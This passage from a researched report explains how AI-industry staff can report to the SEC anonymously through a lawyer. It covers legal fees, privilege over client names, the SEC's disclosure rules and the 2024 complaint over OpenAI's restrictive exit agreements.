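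Lawyers also object to SEC rules other than this deadline. *Reforming Dodd-Frank from the Whistleblower's Vantage* (2023) argues for repealing at least three of the agency's changes to the program. Its evidence includes interviews with two dozen whistleblower lawyers but only two whistleblowers, so it is weaker evidence of clients' needs than of what lawyers want.

### How much an experienced lawyer helps

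The best data on lawyers in the program come from *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, a 2023 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* by Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas. Platt obtained records from the SEC under the Freedom of Information Act. His sample contained 130 SEC awards from the start of the program to the end of 2020, according to his interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Alexander Platt on the Whistleblower Industrial Complex*. People with a lawyer received 87 of the awards, and people without one received 43.

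*The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2022), Platt's earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that represented whistleblowers received about five times as much money in total as unrepresented ones. Since they won about twice as many awards, their average award was roughly two and a half times as large. Clients of lawyers who had won before also received much larger awards than clients of lawyers who had not. One firm's clients collected a fifth of all the money, and about a quarter went to clients of lawyers who used to work at the SEC.

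These figures don't show how much a lawyer improves anyone's chances, because the SEC would not tell Platt how many tips came from people with lawyers. He suspects the vast majority come from people without one. If lawyers filed 10% of tips, a tip filed by a lawyer would have been about 18 times as likely to win an award as one filed without a lawyer, but only twice as likely if lawyers filed half. Even the higher figure could reflect which cases lawyers accept more than the work they do on them, since lawyers who earn nothing from a losing case have good reason to turn weak ones away.

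Platt is harsher, arguing that the SEC has in effect handed the job of sorting tips to a small group of well-connected private lawyers who answer to nobody for their choices. Some former SEC officials have said publicly that they can call old colleagues before filing to find out whether a client's information would interest them.

Whistleblower Network News, which obtained the same records, disputes this. It counted 64 law firms with winning clients, more than 80% of which had never employed a former SEC lawyer, and 54 recipients who had no lawyer. The outlet is hardly neutral, since Stephen Kohn, who represented it in the records request, also represents whistleblowers. Platt's point about money could also still hold, because a few firms can collect a large share of the awards while many others win one each. But the outlet is right that the records contain no direct evidence of favoritism.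 Former SEC lawyers may win more because they know what investigators need, or because people with the strongest evidence seek them out.

The data support asking lawyers about their experience with SEC tips. They give less reason to pay extra for a former SEC official, and no reason to insist on a big firm. Platt found that firms with five or fewer lawyers did well, while large firms that usually defend companies were almost absent. It is also worth asking separately about experience with anonymous filing, because a lawyer may have won large awards for clients who never tried to stay anonymous.

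### When one lawyer represents several colleagues

Colleagues with the same concern often want to share a lawyer, which saves money and makes it easier to combine their evidence. But professional rules generally bar a lawyer from representing clients whose interests conflict unless each client gives informed consent, and some conflicts are too serious for consent to be enough.

Colleagues who share a lawyer can have conflicting interests. One may have helped write the false statement, which the SEC can take into account when it sets an award. One may want to go public while the others want to stay anonymous. If they file separately, the lawyer has to decide whose tip to send first, and the later ones may contain nothing new to the SEC. If the SEC doubts one client's honesty and demands that person's form, it will learn the name of someone who knows who the others are.

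When colleagues share a lawyer, the lawyer should explain before anyone gives details what information they will all see and what will happen if they have a dispute. In many joint arrangements, a lawyer can't keep one client's relevant information from another and may have to stop representing all of them if a dispute arises. Separate lawyers are safer when one colleague took part in the misconduct or faces much more risk than the rest. A client should also ask whether the firm works for the AI company, its investors or its major suppliers.

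### Fees and free help

Most whistleblower lawyers work for a contingency fee, usually 30% to 40% of the award plus expenses, according to Platt. *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide from AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, puts the fee at 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This looks like a mix-up with the share that whistleblowers receive under the False Claims Act, a law on fraud against the government, so Platt's figure is the better one to plan with.

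A contingency fee makes a lawyer affordable to someone with no savings, but it also gives lawyers a reason to prefer cases with large sanctions. Suppose the fee is 35% and the SEC collects everything it is owed. With $2 million in sanctions, the award would be $200,000 to $600,000 and the lawyer would earn $70,000 to $210,000. With $100 million in sanctions, the lawyer would earn $3.5 million to $10.5 million. Below the program's $1 million threshold, the lawyer would earn nothing. A well-founded tip about an exit contract may still be a poor investment for a law firm, especially now that the amount of money the SEC wins is in what WilmerHale calls a continued decline.

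The fee can also set the lawyer's interests against the client's, because the lawyer gains from details that strengthen the tip even if they help identify the client. A client who cares more about staying anonymous than about the award should tell the lawyer so at the start, and get a written agreement that the lawyer will send nothing to the SEC without the client's approval.

Platt wants contingency fees capped and publicly disclosed. According to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Private Lawyers’ Role in Whistleblower Programs*, he argues that after paying their lawyers, represented whistleblowers are often worse off than successful unrepresented ones. By his averages for the SEC program, however, a represented winner would keep about one and a half times as much as an unrepresented winner, even after a 40% fee. A few enormous awards could explain that difference and leave the typical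 client no better off. An anonymous whistleblower who wants an award can't avoid the fee by filing alone, but can compare lawyers. The written agreement should specify who pays the expenses if there is no award, whether the client owes a fee after changing lawyers, and whether the lawyer will handle a dispute with the employer. AIWI puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000.

AI staff can also get free legal advice. AIWI lists three organisations that offer it, all of which allow a first consultation without a name and can make grants towards legal costs:

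- LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) specialises in AI safety and covers legal expenses only, for legal issues in the United States. Applicants don't have to show financial need.
- Psst.org helps tech and AI workers anywhere. It can also pay for living expenses, security and mental health care, but has limited funds for outside lawyers. It runs a service called The Safe that can match people with similar concerns so that they can come forward together.
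- The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers in technology and other industries since 2017. It can pay for outside lawyers as well as living expenses and security.

The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last modified in April 2026, lists LASST's fund as inactive, so a whistleblower should check whether the fund is still taking cases. With any of the three, the person should also ask whether its lawyers will file Form TCR and sign the certification themselves. Free advice about whether to report is useful, but it doesn't meet the SEC's requirement unless a lawyer also files the tip.

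A client can reveal their identity while looking for a lawyer. AIWI's *LASST*, a page on how to approach the fund, warns against using work email, devices or networks, and recommends opening a new account with ProtonMail, an encrypted email service. A personal phone is no safer than a work laptop if it is connected to the office Wi-Fi or has the employer's management software on it. The first message should contain only a very general description of the problem, a way to reply and times to talk. It should leave out anything that might breach a duty of confidentiality to the employer, and the details can wait until the lawyer has checked for conflicts of interest.

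## Who must keep the name secret, and when it can come out

Anyone at a law firm who learns a whistleblower's name has to keep it secret. The duty normally starts at the first consultation, even if the lawyer then turns the case down. This professional duty covers more than attorney-client privilege does. An ethics opinion from the New York County Lawyers Association advises lawyers not to reveal even that they have represented someone without that person's permission, whether or not a court would treat that fact as privileged. The opinion makes an exception where silence would conceal wrongdoing or serve an unlawful purpose.

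This duty stops a lawyer from giving the name to an employer who calls to ask for it, but it doesn't let the lawyer defy a court. Once a lawyer has to testify, the law of privilege decides what they must reveal, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 528* (1981), though they may wait until an appeal court has ruled. An appeal would probably give the client much longer to prepare than the seven days the lawyer has to hand over the signed Form TCR if the SEC suspects a lie and demands it.

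### Why a client's name is usually not privileged

Courts don't usually treat a client's name as part of the privileged conversation between client and lawyer. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 645*, this is because the name doesn't reveal what the two discussed, and clients don't usually give it in order to get advice. Another reason is fairness to opponents. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a standard treatise on evidence, argued that people in a lawsuit are entitled to know who is on the other side.

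Courts make an exception when the client's name would reveal what the client and lawyer discussed. The leading example is *Baird v. Koerner* (1960), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Some businessmen had underpaid their taxes, and nobody was investigating them. Their attorney hired Alva Baird, a Los Angeles tax lawyer, who mailed the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a cashier's check for $12,706.85 in August 1956. Baird wrote in his cover letter that the money was for one or more taxpayers whose names he had not been told. The IRS demanded the names of the taxpayers and of the attorney and accountants who had dealt with him. Baird refused, and a trial judge held him in contempt and ordered him into custody until he answered, though he stayed free during his appeal.

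The Ninth Circuit ruled for Baird. The government had only one use for the names, which was to find out who believed they owed tax, and that belief was the reason the clients had wanted a lawyer. Naming them would therefore have revealed a confidence. The judges listed four situations in which a client could lose this protection:

- The client has gone to court.
- Someone other than the client or the client's agent hired the lawyer.
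- The client wants help with a future crime or fraud.
- The lawyer is a defendant in a criminal case.

None of these describes a typical whistleblower who files a tip and doesn't sue. But Baird's clients had also kept their names from the lawyer who dealt with the government. An SEC whistleblower can't do that, because the SEC requires the lawyer who files the tip to check the client's identification.

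A New York case from the same year, *Matter of Kaplan (Blumenfeld)* (1960), is closer to whistleblowing. A member of an association of fruit merchants told its lawyer that trucks were parking illegally near a pier with the support of two powerful politicians, who shared in the profits. The lawyer gave this information to city officials but refused to tell the city's Commissioner of Investigation which merchant it came from, and a judge ordered him jailed until he did. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed the order. It reasoned that a client's words usually need protection more than the client's name does, but here the officials already had the information and the merchant might face reprisals if he were named. The court also gave weight to the fact that the merchant was trying to expose wrongdoing rather than hide it.

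That nearly describes an anonymous tip to the SEC. But *Kaplan* has weaknesses as a precedent. The court also had a second, narrower reason for its decision: nobody had subpoenaed the lawyer. And it is a state decision, while federal courts apply federal privilege law to cases under federal statutes such as the securities laws.

Federal judges have been less willing to protect clients' names. *Baird* relied on California's privilege law, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected the use of state privilege law in tax investigations in *Colton v. United States* (1962). In a passage from *Dole v. Milonas* (1989) quoted by the legal research service Alexi, the Ninth Circuit explained that the names in *Baird* were protected because revealing them, in those circumstances, amounted to revealing what the clients had told their lawyer, not because the names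 were incriminating.

The Fifth Circuit's *Taylor Lohmeyer Law Firm P.L.L.C. v. United States* (2020) shows how narrow the exception has become. The IRS had found that a client of a Texas law firm had more than $5 million in unreported income, and that the firm had formed eight offshore entities for him. The IRS then demanded records that could identify every US client for whom the firm had set up foreign accounts or entities between 1995 and 2017. The firm replied that all the records were privileged because they would reveal its clients' names.

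The Fifth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a name would tell the IRS only that the person had used at least one of many services, not what advice they had asked for or why. The court contrasted this with *United States v. Liebman* (1984), in which the IRS already knew that a firm had told clients they could deduct a particular fee, and wanted the names of those who had paid it. Naming those clients would have revealed the advice they had received. The Texas firm had also claimed privilege over everything at once instead of document by document, which courts dislike. *IRS Fishing Expedition Is Successful and Raises Important Attorney-Client Privilege Concerns* (Dawson and Packman, 2020) reports that the full Fifth Circuit voted 9 to 8 against rehearing the case, so the law is less settled than the decision might suggest.

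### If an employer subpoenas the lawyer

An employer's subpoena to a whistleblower's lawyer for the client's name would probably fail in most cases, more because the employer couldn't show a need for the name than because the name is privileged.

An employer has to know which lawyer to subpoena for the name, and the SEC doesn't normally reveal that. The employer also needs a lawsuit, or a court's permission to question someone before suing. In *D'Alessio v. Gilberg*, a woman wanted a lawyer to name a client who had consulted him about a possible role in a fatal hit-and-run accident. The New York Appellate Division held in 1994 that the name was privileged, according to Lexplug's summary of the case. The court noted that she had not yet sued the client, so she was not a litigant trying to learn who her opponent was. An employer looking for a source before suing anyone would be in a similar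 position.

The employer could try to get around this by suing the unnamed employee for breaking a nondisclosure agreement, then arguing that it was entitled to know whom it was suing. Because a contract claim arises under state law, state privilege law would normally apply, and a lawyer in New York could cite *Kaplan*. The lawsuit might also violate Rule 21F-17(a), which bans impeding reports to the SEC. In the Collector's Coffee case, the SEC accused a company and its chief executive of breaking the rule by, among other things, suing investors to discourage them from reporting. The judge rejected the defendants' argument that the rule protects only employees, according to the law firm Troutman (2021). A single subpoena in a genuine lawsuit is harder to call obstruction, but an employer would have to consider how the SEC would view it.

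If a judge did reach the question of privilege, much would depend on what the employer had asked. "Who hired you to report us to the SEC?" resembles the question in *Liebman*, because the answer would reveal why the person named went to a lawyer. A request for the names of all the company's staff who have consulted the firm is more like the one in *Taylor Lohmeyer*. The answer would reveal less about each person, so the claim of privilege would be weaker, but the request would be easier to challenge as too broad.

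Courts can narrow broad requests, even from the SEC. After a cyberattack on the law firm Covington, the agency demanded the names of nearly 300 of the firm's clients, and Covington claimed privilege over all of them. The judge ordered it to reveal only the seven whose market-sensitive information might have been exposed, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge whittles SEC request for names of nearly 300 BigLaw clients*. Privilege did not protect those seven names, and the others stayed secret because the SEC had asked for more than it needed.

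The employer's best argument on privilege is that the client always meant the SEC to read the tip, so its contents were never confidential between client and lawyer, and naming the client would not reveal a confidence. *Kaplan* is a good answer, since the officials in that case also had the information already, but a federal judge doesn't have to follow it. The lawyer could also reply that the client's reason for hiring a lawyer, to report without being named, was itself confidential. That argument is reasonable, but a client who relied on it would be risking their career.

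A client can also weaken the protection without meaning to. *Ex-Latham Atty Must Turn Over SEC Whistleblower Docs* (Corso, 2024) reports that in October 2024 a New Jersey federal judge ordered a retired lawyer to hand over his communications with two SEC whistleblowers after one of them dropped his objections. Colleagues who report together should agree in advance how they would respond to a subpoena.

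Helping with a private lawsuit is riskier still. In 2011, shareholders suing the audience research company Arbitron relied on 11 former employees, whom they described only as "Confidential Informants". A New York federal court ordered the shareholders to identify all 11, according to Troutman's *Securities Action Plaintiff Required to Identify Confidential Informants*. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011), writing from the companies' side, complained that companies could unmask witnesses in private lawsuits but not in SEC enforcement actions. That slightly overstates the difference, because a defendant can sometimes learn a name in an SEC case too, but a whistleblower who has filed anonymously still has good reason to be cautious about also talking to shareholders' lawyers.

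### When the SEC may disclose identifying information

The SEC must keep identifying facts secret as well as names, so its duty still matters when the whistleblower is anonymous. Under Rule 21F-7, as FindLaw reproduces it, the duty applies only if the whistleblower filed through the SEC's official process.

The exception most likely to expose a whistleblower to their employer is for public cases. The SEC may have to give identifying information to a defendant once it has filed a public case, or once another authority that received the information from the SEC has filed one. A private investigation doesn't trigger this exception. In practice, a case that the company settles on the day it becomes public shouldn't either, because the company has no defense to prepare. The risk is higher when the company fights the case and the SEC needs the whistleblower's testimony. It is highest in a criminal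 prosecution, because the Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, as the SEC acknowledged when it adopted the rule.

The SEC can also share identifying information with other authorities if it decides that this is necessary to protect investors and serve the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act. The U.S. Code lists who may receive it:

- the US Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department
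- other federal regulators
- the securities industry's self-regulatory organizations
- state regulators, and state attorneys general in connection with a criminal investigation
- the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors
- foreign securities regulators and law enforcement authorities

The American recipients have to keep the information as secret as the SEC does. Foreign authorities only have to give whatever assurances the SEC considers appropriate. One commenter on the draft rule objected that a whistleblower would have to trust the other country's regulators. In response, the SEC changed the rule to say that it "will", rather than "may", decide what assurances it needs. The change obliges the SEC to consider the question each time but sets no minimum standard. Someone reporting an AI company with offices in several countries should therefore ask their lawyer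 which foreign authorities might become involved.

Criminal investigations have a broader exception. Section 21F does not limit the Attorney General's power to present evidence to a grand jury, or to share it with potential witnesses or defendants during an investigation. A suspect could therefore see identifying material before being publicly charged. Rule 21F-7 also permits disclosures under the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on federal records about individuals, which lets agencies release records to congressional committees or in response to court orders.

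An employer can't avoid these limits by requesting the file under the Freedom of Information Act, because Congress expressly exempted information that could identify an SEC whistleblower. Unlike some of the Act's other exemptions, this one doesn't require the SEC to weigh the public interest in each request.

The SEC doesn't have to warn whistleblowers before an authorized disclosure of their identity. They have little recourse after an unauthorized disclosure, because Section 21F has no provision for suing the agency over a leak.

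### When a defendant demands the source's name

Even in a public case, a defendant doesn't automatically learn who reported them. The government can invoke the informer's privilege, which lets it withhold the identity of people who report violations of the law. The privilege belongs to the government, so a whistleblower can't insist on it and the government can choose to give it up.

Judges override the privilege when the defendant needs the informer's name for a fair trial. The defendant has to show that the information is material to the defense, according to Presnell on Privileges' *Informer's Privilege Prevents Disclosure of Confidential Informant in ISIS-Related Prosecution* (2016), and courts protect a mere tipster more readily than someone who took part in the events. In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), its main decision on the privilege, the Supreme Court held that the government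 could not withhold the identity of an informer who had been the only participant in a drug deal besides the defendant. The privilege also applies in civil cases. Judges are less likely to override it there because a defendant rarely needs the informer's name to prepare and has less at stake than in a criminal trial, according to *Informers In Civil Cases*.

At an AI company, a tester who tells the SEC where to find a failed result is close to being a mere tipster. The SEC can prove its case with the test record and the company's statement to investors, so the tester's identity makes no difference to the defense. An employee who was at the meeting where executives agreed to misreport the result is a witness to the fraud. If the SEC relies on that employee's account of the meeting, the company has a strong claim to know who gave it.

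Few reported rulings address whether the SEC must name a tipster. *SEC v. Gowrish*, an insider trading case in California, involved a similar question. Vinayak Gowrish asked the government for documents that included notes of witness interviews, and the government argued that they were privileged as law enforcement records. In the *Order Granting Administrative Motion to Submit Documents in Camera and Under Seal* (2010), the judge read the documents privately, then granted Gowrish's request in part. The government's claim was weak because the SEC had already told Gowrish who the witnesses were, so secrecy could no longer protect their identities.

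Defendants don't always get such notes. In a later SEC case against the credit reporting company Microbilt and others, a federal judge ruled that notes of witness interviews were attorney work product, meaning material that lawyers prepare for litigation. The defendants could not have them even in redacted form, according to Securities Docket. The rule exists to protect the SEC's trial preparation, so any benefit to a whistleblower is incidental.

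A court can't make the SEC produce a whistleblower's name that it doesn't have. But the SEC knows the lawyer's name, and a judge who found the whistleblower's identity essential could order the agency to disclose who the lawyer is. The company would then know whom to subpoena. Unlike an employer that is only looking for a source, it would also have a pending case and a reason for needing the name. An anonymous whistleblower is therefore most exposed if the SEC's case goes to trial and depends on what that person saw.

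### What anonymity adds, and where it stops

A name can also get out without a court order. The SEC's Office of Inspector General, which investigates the agency's staff, found that an enforcement attorney had sent more than 500 emails containing nonpublic information to and from a personal account over four years. Some of the emails identified whistleblowers. He had attended more than a dozen training sessions on the rules, and colleagues had counseled him at least five times. Federal prosecutors declined to bring a case, and he retired in April 2025.

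These were the failings of one man, and the SEC's whistleblower office has a reputation for taking secrecy seriously. Russell-Kraft (2014), in *SEC Whistleblower Head Calls Tipster Identity 'Sacrosanct'*, reported that the office's first director, Sean McKessy, made protecting tipsters his first task, even if it meant giving up the SEC's direct line to other law enforcement agencies. But a whistleblower doesn't choose which employees handle the tip. Emails about an anonymous whistleblower could have leaked the lawyer's name and the facts of the tip, but not the client's name.

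Anonymity would have helped less in another case. SEC OIG (2026) found that an attorney in the agency's Salt Lake office had recorded an interview without the knowledge of the whistleblower or his lawyer, who was also present, and had run the recording through an unapproved AI transcription service. Even if the whistleblower had been anonymous, the recording would have contained his voice and his account of what he knew.

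The SEC can also expose an anonymous whistleblower through the evidence it shows people. Orrick's *And the Whistle Blows…* recounts how an SEC attorney showed an executive a whistleblower's notebook and the executive recognized the handwriting. Anonymity can make this mistake more likely, because an investigator who doesn't know that the whistleblower works on the evaluation team may not see the danger of showing the company a memo that only one tester received. When filing the tip, the lawyer should therefore point out any documents that could identify the whistleblower.

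Many of the points at which a name can come out depend on the client's own choices, such as whether to sue or claim an award. Withdrawing later doesn't undo a tip, because the SEC can keep investigating without the whistleblower's help. Someone who takes a dispute over an award to court can ask to use a pseudonym. *Exhibits to Doe Application for Extension to File Cert* (2026) shows one whistleblower still litigating as "Doe" on the way to the Supreme Court. But this isn't foolproof. BrokeAndBroker's *Identities of SEC Whistleblower and Respondent Bank Outed* describes a 2020 SEC order that named a claimant who had appealed.

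| Moment | Who learns the name | Can the client prevent it by stopping? |
|---|---|---|
| The client hires a lawyer | The lawyer and some of the firm's staff | Only before giving the name, though the duty of secrecy continues afterwards |
| The SEC suspects a deliberate lie and demands the signed form | The SEC | Not after filing, because the client can't withdraw consent |
| The employer subpoenas the lawyer and wins | The employer, and the public if the court doesn't seal the record | No, but the lawyer can object and appeal |
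| The SEC sends the tip to prosecutors or another regulator | Nobody, if the SEC doesn't have the name, though the facts may identify the client | No |
| The SEC or prosecutors need the client as a witness in a public case | The authority, the defendant and usually the public | Sometimes, by declining to volunteer, but a witness they have identified can receive a subpoena |
| The client helps shareholders who are suing the company | The shareholders' lawyers, and the company if the court orders it | Yes, by not helping, but probably not once the lawsuit relies on the client |
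| The client sues the employer for retaliation | The employer and usually the public | Yes, until the client files the lawsuit |
| The client claims an award | The SEC | Yes, by giving up the award before disclosing the name |
| The client appeals the SEC's decision on an award | The court, and the public unless the client can use a pseudonym | Yes, by not appealing |
| The employer works out the source from the facts | The employer | No, once the SEC has started asking questions |

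## How OpenAI staff used the procedure in 2024

In 2024, one or more current or former OpenAI staff members reported the company's contracts to the SEC through the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. Their names still don't seem to be public. Having a lawyer helped keep them anonymous, and so did the evidence, since the only documents publicly known to be in the complaint are contracts of a kind that hundreds of people had signed.

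### The exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, over time. On May 17, 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

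The terms of the exit agreement had stayed secret because the people who signed it had promised not to mention them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety, left in the spring of 2024 without signing. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that he risked equity worth about $1.7 million to $2 million, which he put at 85% of his family's net worth. Because he hadn't signed, he could talk about the agreement, although he still had confidentiality obligations from when he joined.

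OpenAI backed down within a week. Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never used the clause and that he hadn't known about it. Documents leaked to Vox then suggested that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat, Gizmodo reported. On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, the promise not to criticize the company, and said it would drop the clause from its exit papers. The release did not cover agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the former employee.

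Outsiders could not easily tell how many people OpenAI had released from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had said publicly that they were free. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper replied that she was confident the release was wide. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand had all since told her that OpenAI had released them.

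The emails they received varied, though. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee quoted an email that lifted only the bans on criticizing OpenAI and recruiting its staff. A person with that email could criticize the company in public and still be unsure whether other clauses restricted what they could tell a regulator. Most of the complaint to the SEC was about those other clauses.

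### The complaint, the letter and the leak

According to *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, one or more whistleblowers asked Kohn's firm whether OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements were legal. The firm decided that they were not and filed a formal complaint with the SEC, asking it to investigate the contracts and any misconduct that they might have frightened employees out of reporting. On July 1, Kohn followed the complaint with a seven-page letter urging Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, to act quickly. The complaint was recent at that point, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, but its exact date is unclear.

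The letter to Gensler was an optional way of pressing for action, not part of the filing procedure, but it is the document that became public. The Washington Post published it on July 13, 12 days after Kohn sent it, although its pages were marked "strictly confidential".

The Post got the letter from a "Congressional source", according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, gave copies to other news organizations and told the Associated Press that whistleblowers had provided it. The leak doesn't appear to have come from the SEC. The agency's duty of secrecy doesn't apply to a senator who receives a document directly from a whistleblower, so anyone who sends one to Congress risks having their employer read it.

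This complaint is separate from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from the previous month, though people often confuse the two. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind posted the letter on June 4, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They addressed it to AI companies, not a regulator, and asked the companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, create anonymous ways to report risks, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who disclosed risks. A different lawyer, the Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig, represented the signatories for free.

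According to AIWI, seven of the open letter's 13 signers gave their names and six signed anonymously. Those six were not using the SEC's procedure for anonymous whistleblowers, since signing an open letter is not a report to the SEC and can't earn an award. Some of the same people may have been behind both the letter and the SEC complaint, but nothing public shows that they were.

### What Rule 21F-17(a) forbids

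The SEC complaint relied mainly on Rule 21F-17(a), which has been in force since August 2011. The rule forbids "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, but the SEC also treats the wording of a contract as an action, even if the company never enforces it.

The SEC found a violation in *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) because the shoe retailer had departing staff sign away their right to whistleblower awards. It did so even though it knew of no case in which the company had enforced the clause or anyone had kept quiet because of it.

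That makes the rule unusually convenient for an anonymous whistleblower, because the contract can prove the violation by itself and investigators don't need a witness to testify that the clause silenced them. The SEC could also bring a case even if most signatories had not felt silenced, which OpenAI might have raised as an objection. One former employee who signed the exit agreement wrote on LessWrong that fear of a financial penalty had never affected what they said.

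OpenAI was and is a private company, but the rule applies to any "person", not just to listed companies. The fraud rules cover private companies too, so their employees can have violations to report. The SEC (2023) applied the rule to Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, over separation agreements in which staff gave up their right to whistleblower awards. Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. An SEC regional director said at the time that "both private and public companies" had to comply.

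Monolith was the first private company outside brokerage and investment advice that the SEC charged under the rule, according to *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company*. Only 22 former employees had signed its agreements. The company had 236 employees, according to the law firm Wiley's *Think Because You Are a Private Company*, considerably fewer than OpenAI.

These orders are weaker as precedents because the companies agreed to them. When a company settles, the SEC doesn't have to prove its interpretation to a judge, and the Foot Locker order includes a note that its findings bind nobody else. OpenAI could argue in court that a person who gives up an award remains free to report, so nothing has impeded them. The SEC answers that Congress created awards to get people to report, and that removing the award removes a reason to come forward. That is a sensible reading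 of a law built around financial incentives, but a company with enough money and a strong wish to avoid an adverse finding might challenge it in court.

### The four alleged violations

Kohn alleged at least four violations in the letter and cited earlier SEC cases for each. The contracts he attached to the complaint are not public, so nobody outside the SEC, OpenAI and the whistleblowers' side can fully check his description of them. OpenAI may also have had other documents that made exceptions for reports to regulators.

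A non-disparagement clause bans employees from criticizing the company, and telling the SEC that the company misled investors is criticism. If the clause has no exception for reports to the SEC, an employee who reads it literally will conclude that such a report would break it. Kohn cited the SEC's June 2022 order against Brink's, the cash transport company.

Kohn alleged that OpenAI required employees to get its permission before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. He cited the SEC's 2015 case against the engineering contractor KBR, the agency's first about an improper nondisclosure agreement. According to the SEC's order, KBR had witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they would not discuss the interview or its subject without "the prior authorization of the Law Department". The statement warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. According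 to the SEC (2015), KBR paid $130,000 and changed the wording.

An employee who obeys a consent clause cannot report anonymously, because they have to identify themselves to the company before reporting anything to the SEC. A duty to notify the company has almost the same effect. Nicodemus reports in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights* that the whistleblowers alleged OpenAI imposed such a duty too.

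If a contract forbids anyone to show it to others, an unlawful clause in it is unlikely to come to light. Kohn cited the SEC's January 2024 case against J.P. Morgan Securities, which paid $18 million. The agreements in that case required clients, rather than employees, to keep confidential the facts about their accounts and even the existence of the agreement. The exit agreement that Vox described had a similar term, although that agreement may not be among the contracts in the complaint.

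Kohn alleged that employees had to waive whistleblower awards, which Congress created to encourage reporting. He cited the SEC's 2016 order against BlueLinx, a building products distributor, and several later cases. A waiver can also make it harder to report anonymously, because a lawyer who expects to be paid from the award has little reason to take the case. The SEC treats such waivers as unlawful, but an employee who doesn't know that may give up before asking a lawyer.

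The consent clause and the award waiver look like the strongest of the four allegations, assuming Kohn described them correctly. A consent clause directly restricts contact with the SEC, and the agency has repeatedly punished companies for award waivers, including one private company. The allegation about the ban on criticism depends more on the rest of the contract, because a clear exception there could have protected reports to regulators.

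### Whether it was too late to matter

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The company did not answer the four allegations individually.

That reply addressed one allegation and perhaps part of another. A company can drop a ban on criticism and have a policy that lets people report without restoring their right to an award. Foot Locker's contracts expressly allowed former staff to file a charge with the SEC or take part in its investigations, but the SEC still found a violation because the next sentence made those staff give up any monetary award.

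Kohn expected OpenAI to argue that it had already fixed the problem, and wrote to Gensler about the company's "prior" agreements. He pointed out that the SEC had sanctioned KBR even though KBR agreed to change its wording and contact people who had signed the old statement. Foot Locker's later settlement supports his argument. The company began removing its award waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, but missed some templates until June. The SEC took account of its cooperation and still imposed a penalty.

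There is a reasonable case for leaving alone a company that corrects itself, since the SEC has limited staff and wants to encourage voluntary repairs. But a new template helps only people who sign it. Someone who left OpenAI in 2022 may still have the old agreement in a drawer and believe it. Kohn's requests to the SEC dealt with those people as well as with future contracts:

- OpenAI should give the SEC every contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement.
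- It should tell all past and current employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC.
- It should pay a fine for the improper agreements.
- It should correct the culture of secrecy that the agreements had created.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, to the extent the agency thought appropriate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Notice to former employees was probably the most useful of the four requests, because it would have told them which clauses still applied and cost the company little. The request about culture is much harder for a securities regulator to enforce.

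### Congress and OpenAI's new policies

Congress responded publicly before the SEC did. AIWI reports that in July, five senators wrote to Altman asking him to confirm that OpenAI would remove any provisions it could use to penalize employees who raised concerns. Grassley's staff spoke to OpenAI's on July 19 and July 29 and asked for records. Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman on August 1, asking him to answer by August 15 whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many SEC investigations it had faced since the start of 2023, and how many employees had asked it for permission to give information to federal authorities.

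The question about permission shows the danger of a consent clause. If anyone had asked OpenAI for permission to talk to the government, the company would have had a record of who they were and what they wanted to discuss. Grassley asked for all records of each request, so Congress could also have received a copy.

In October 2024, OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy*, which confirmed that the company did not prohibit anyone from reporting to the SEC or giving it documents. The policy also barred staff from trying to identify people who used the company's anonymous hotline, but it did not extend that protection to people who went to the SEC instead. It did not mention whistleblower awards, so it left open whether people who had signed a waiver could still collect one.

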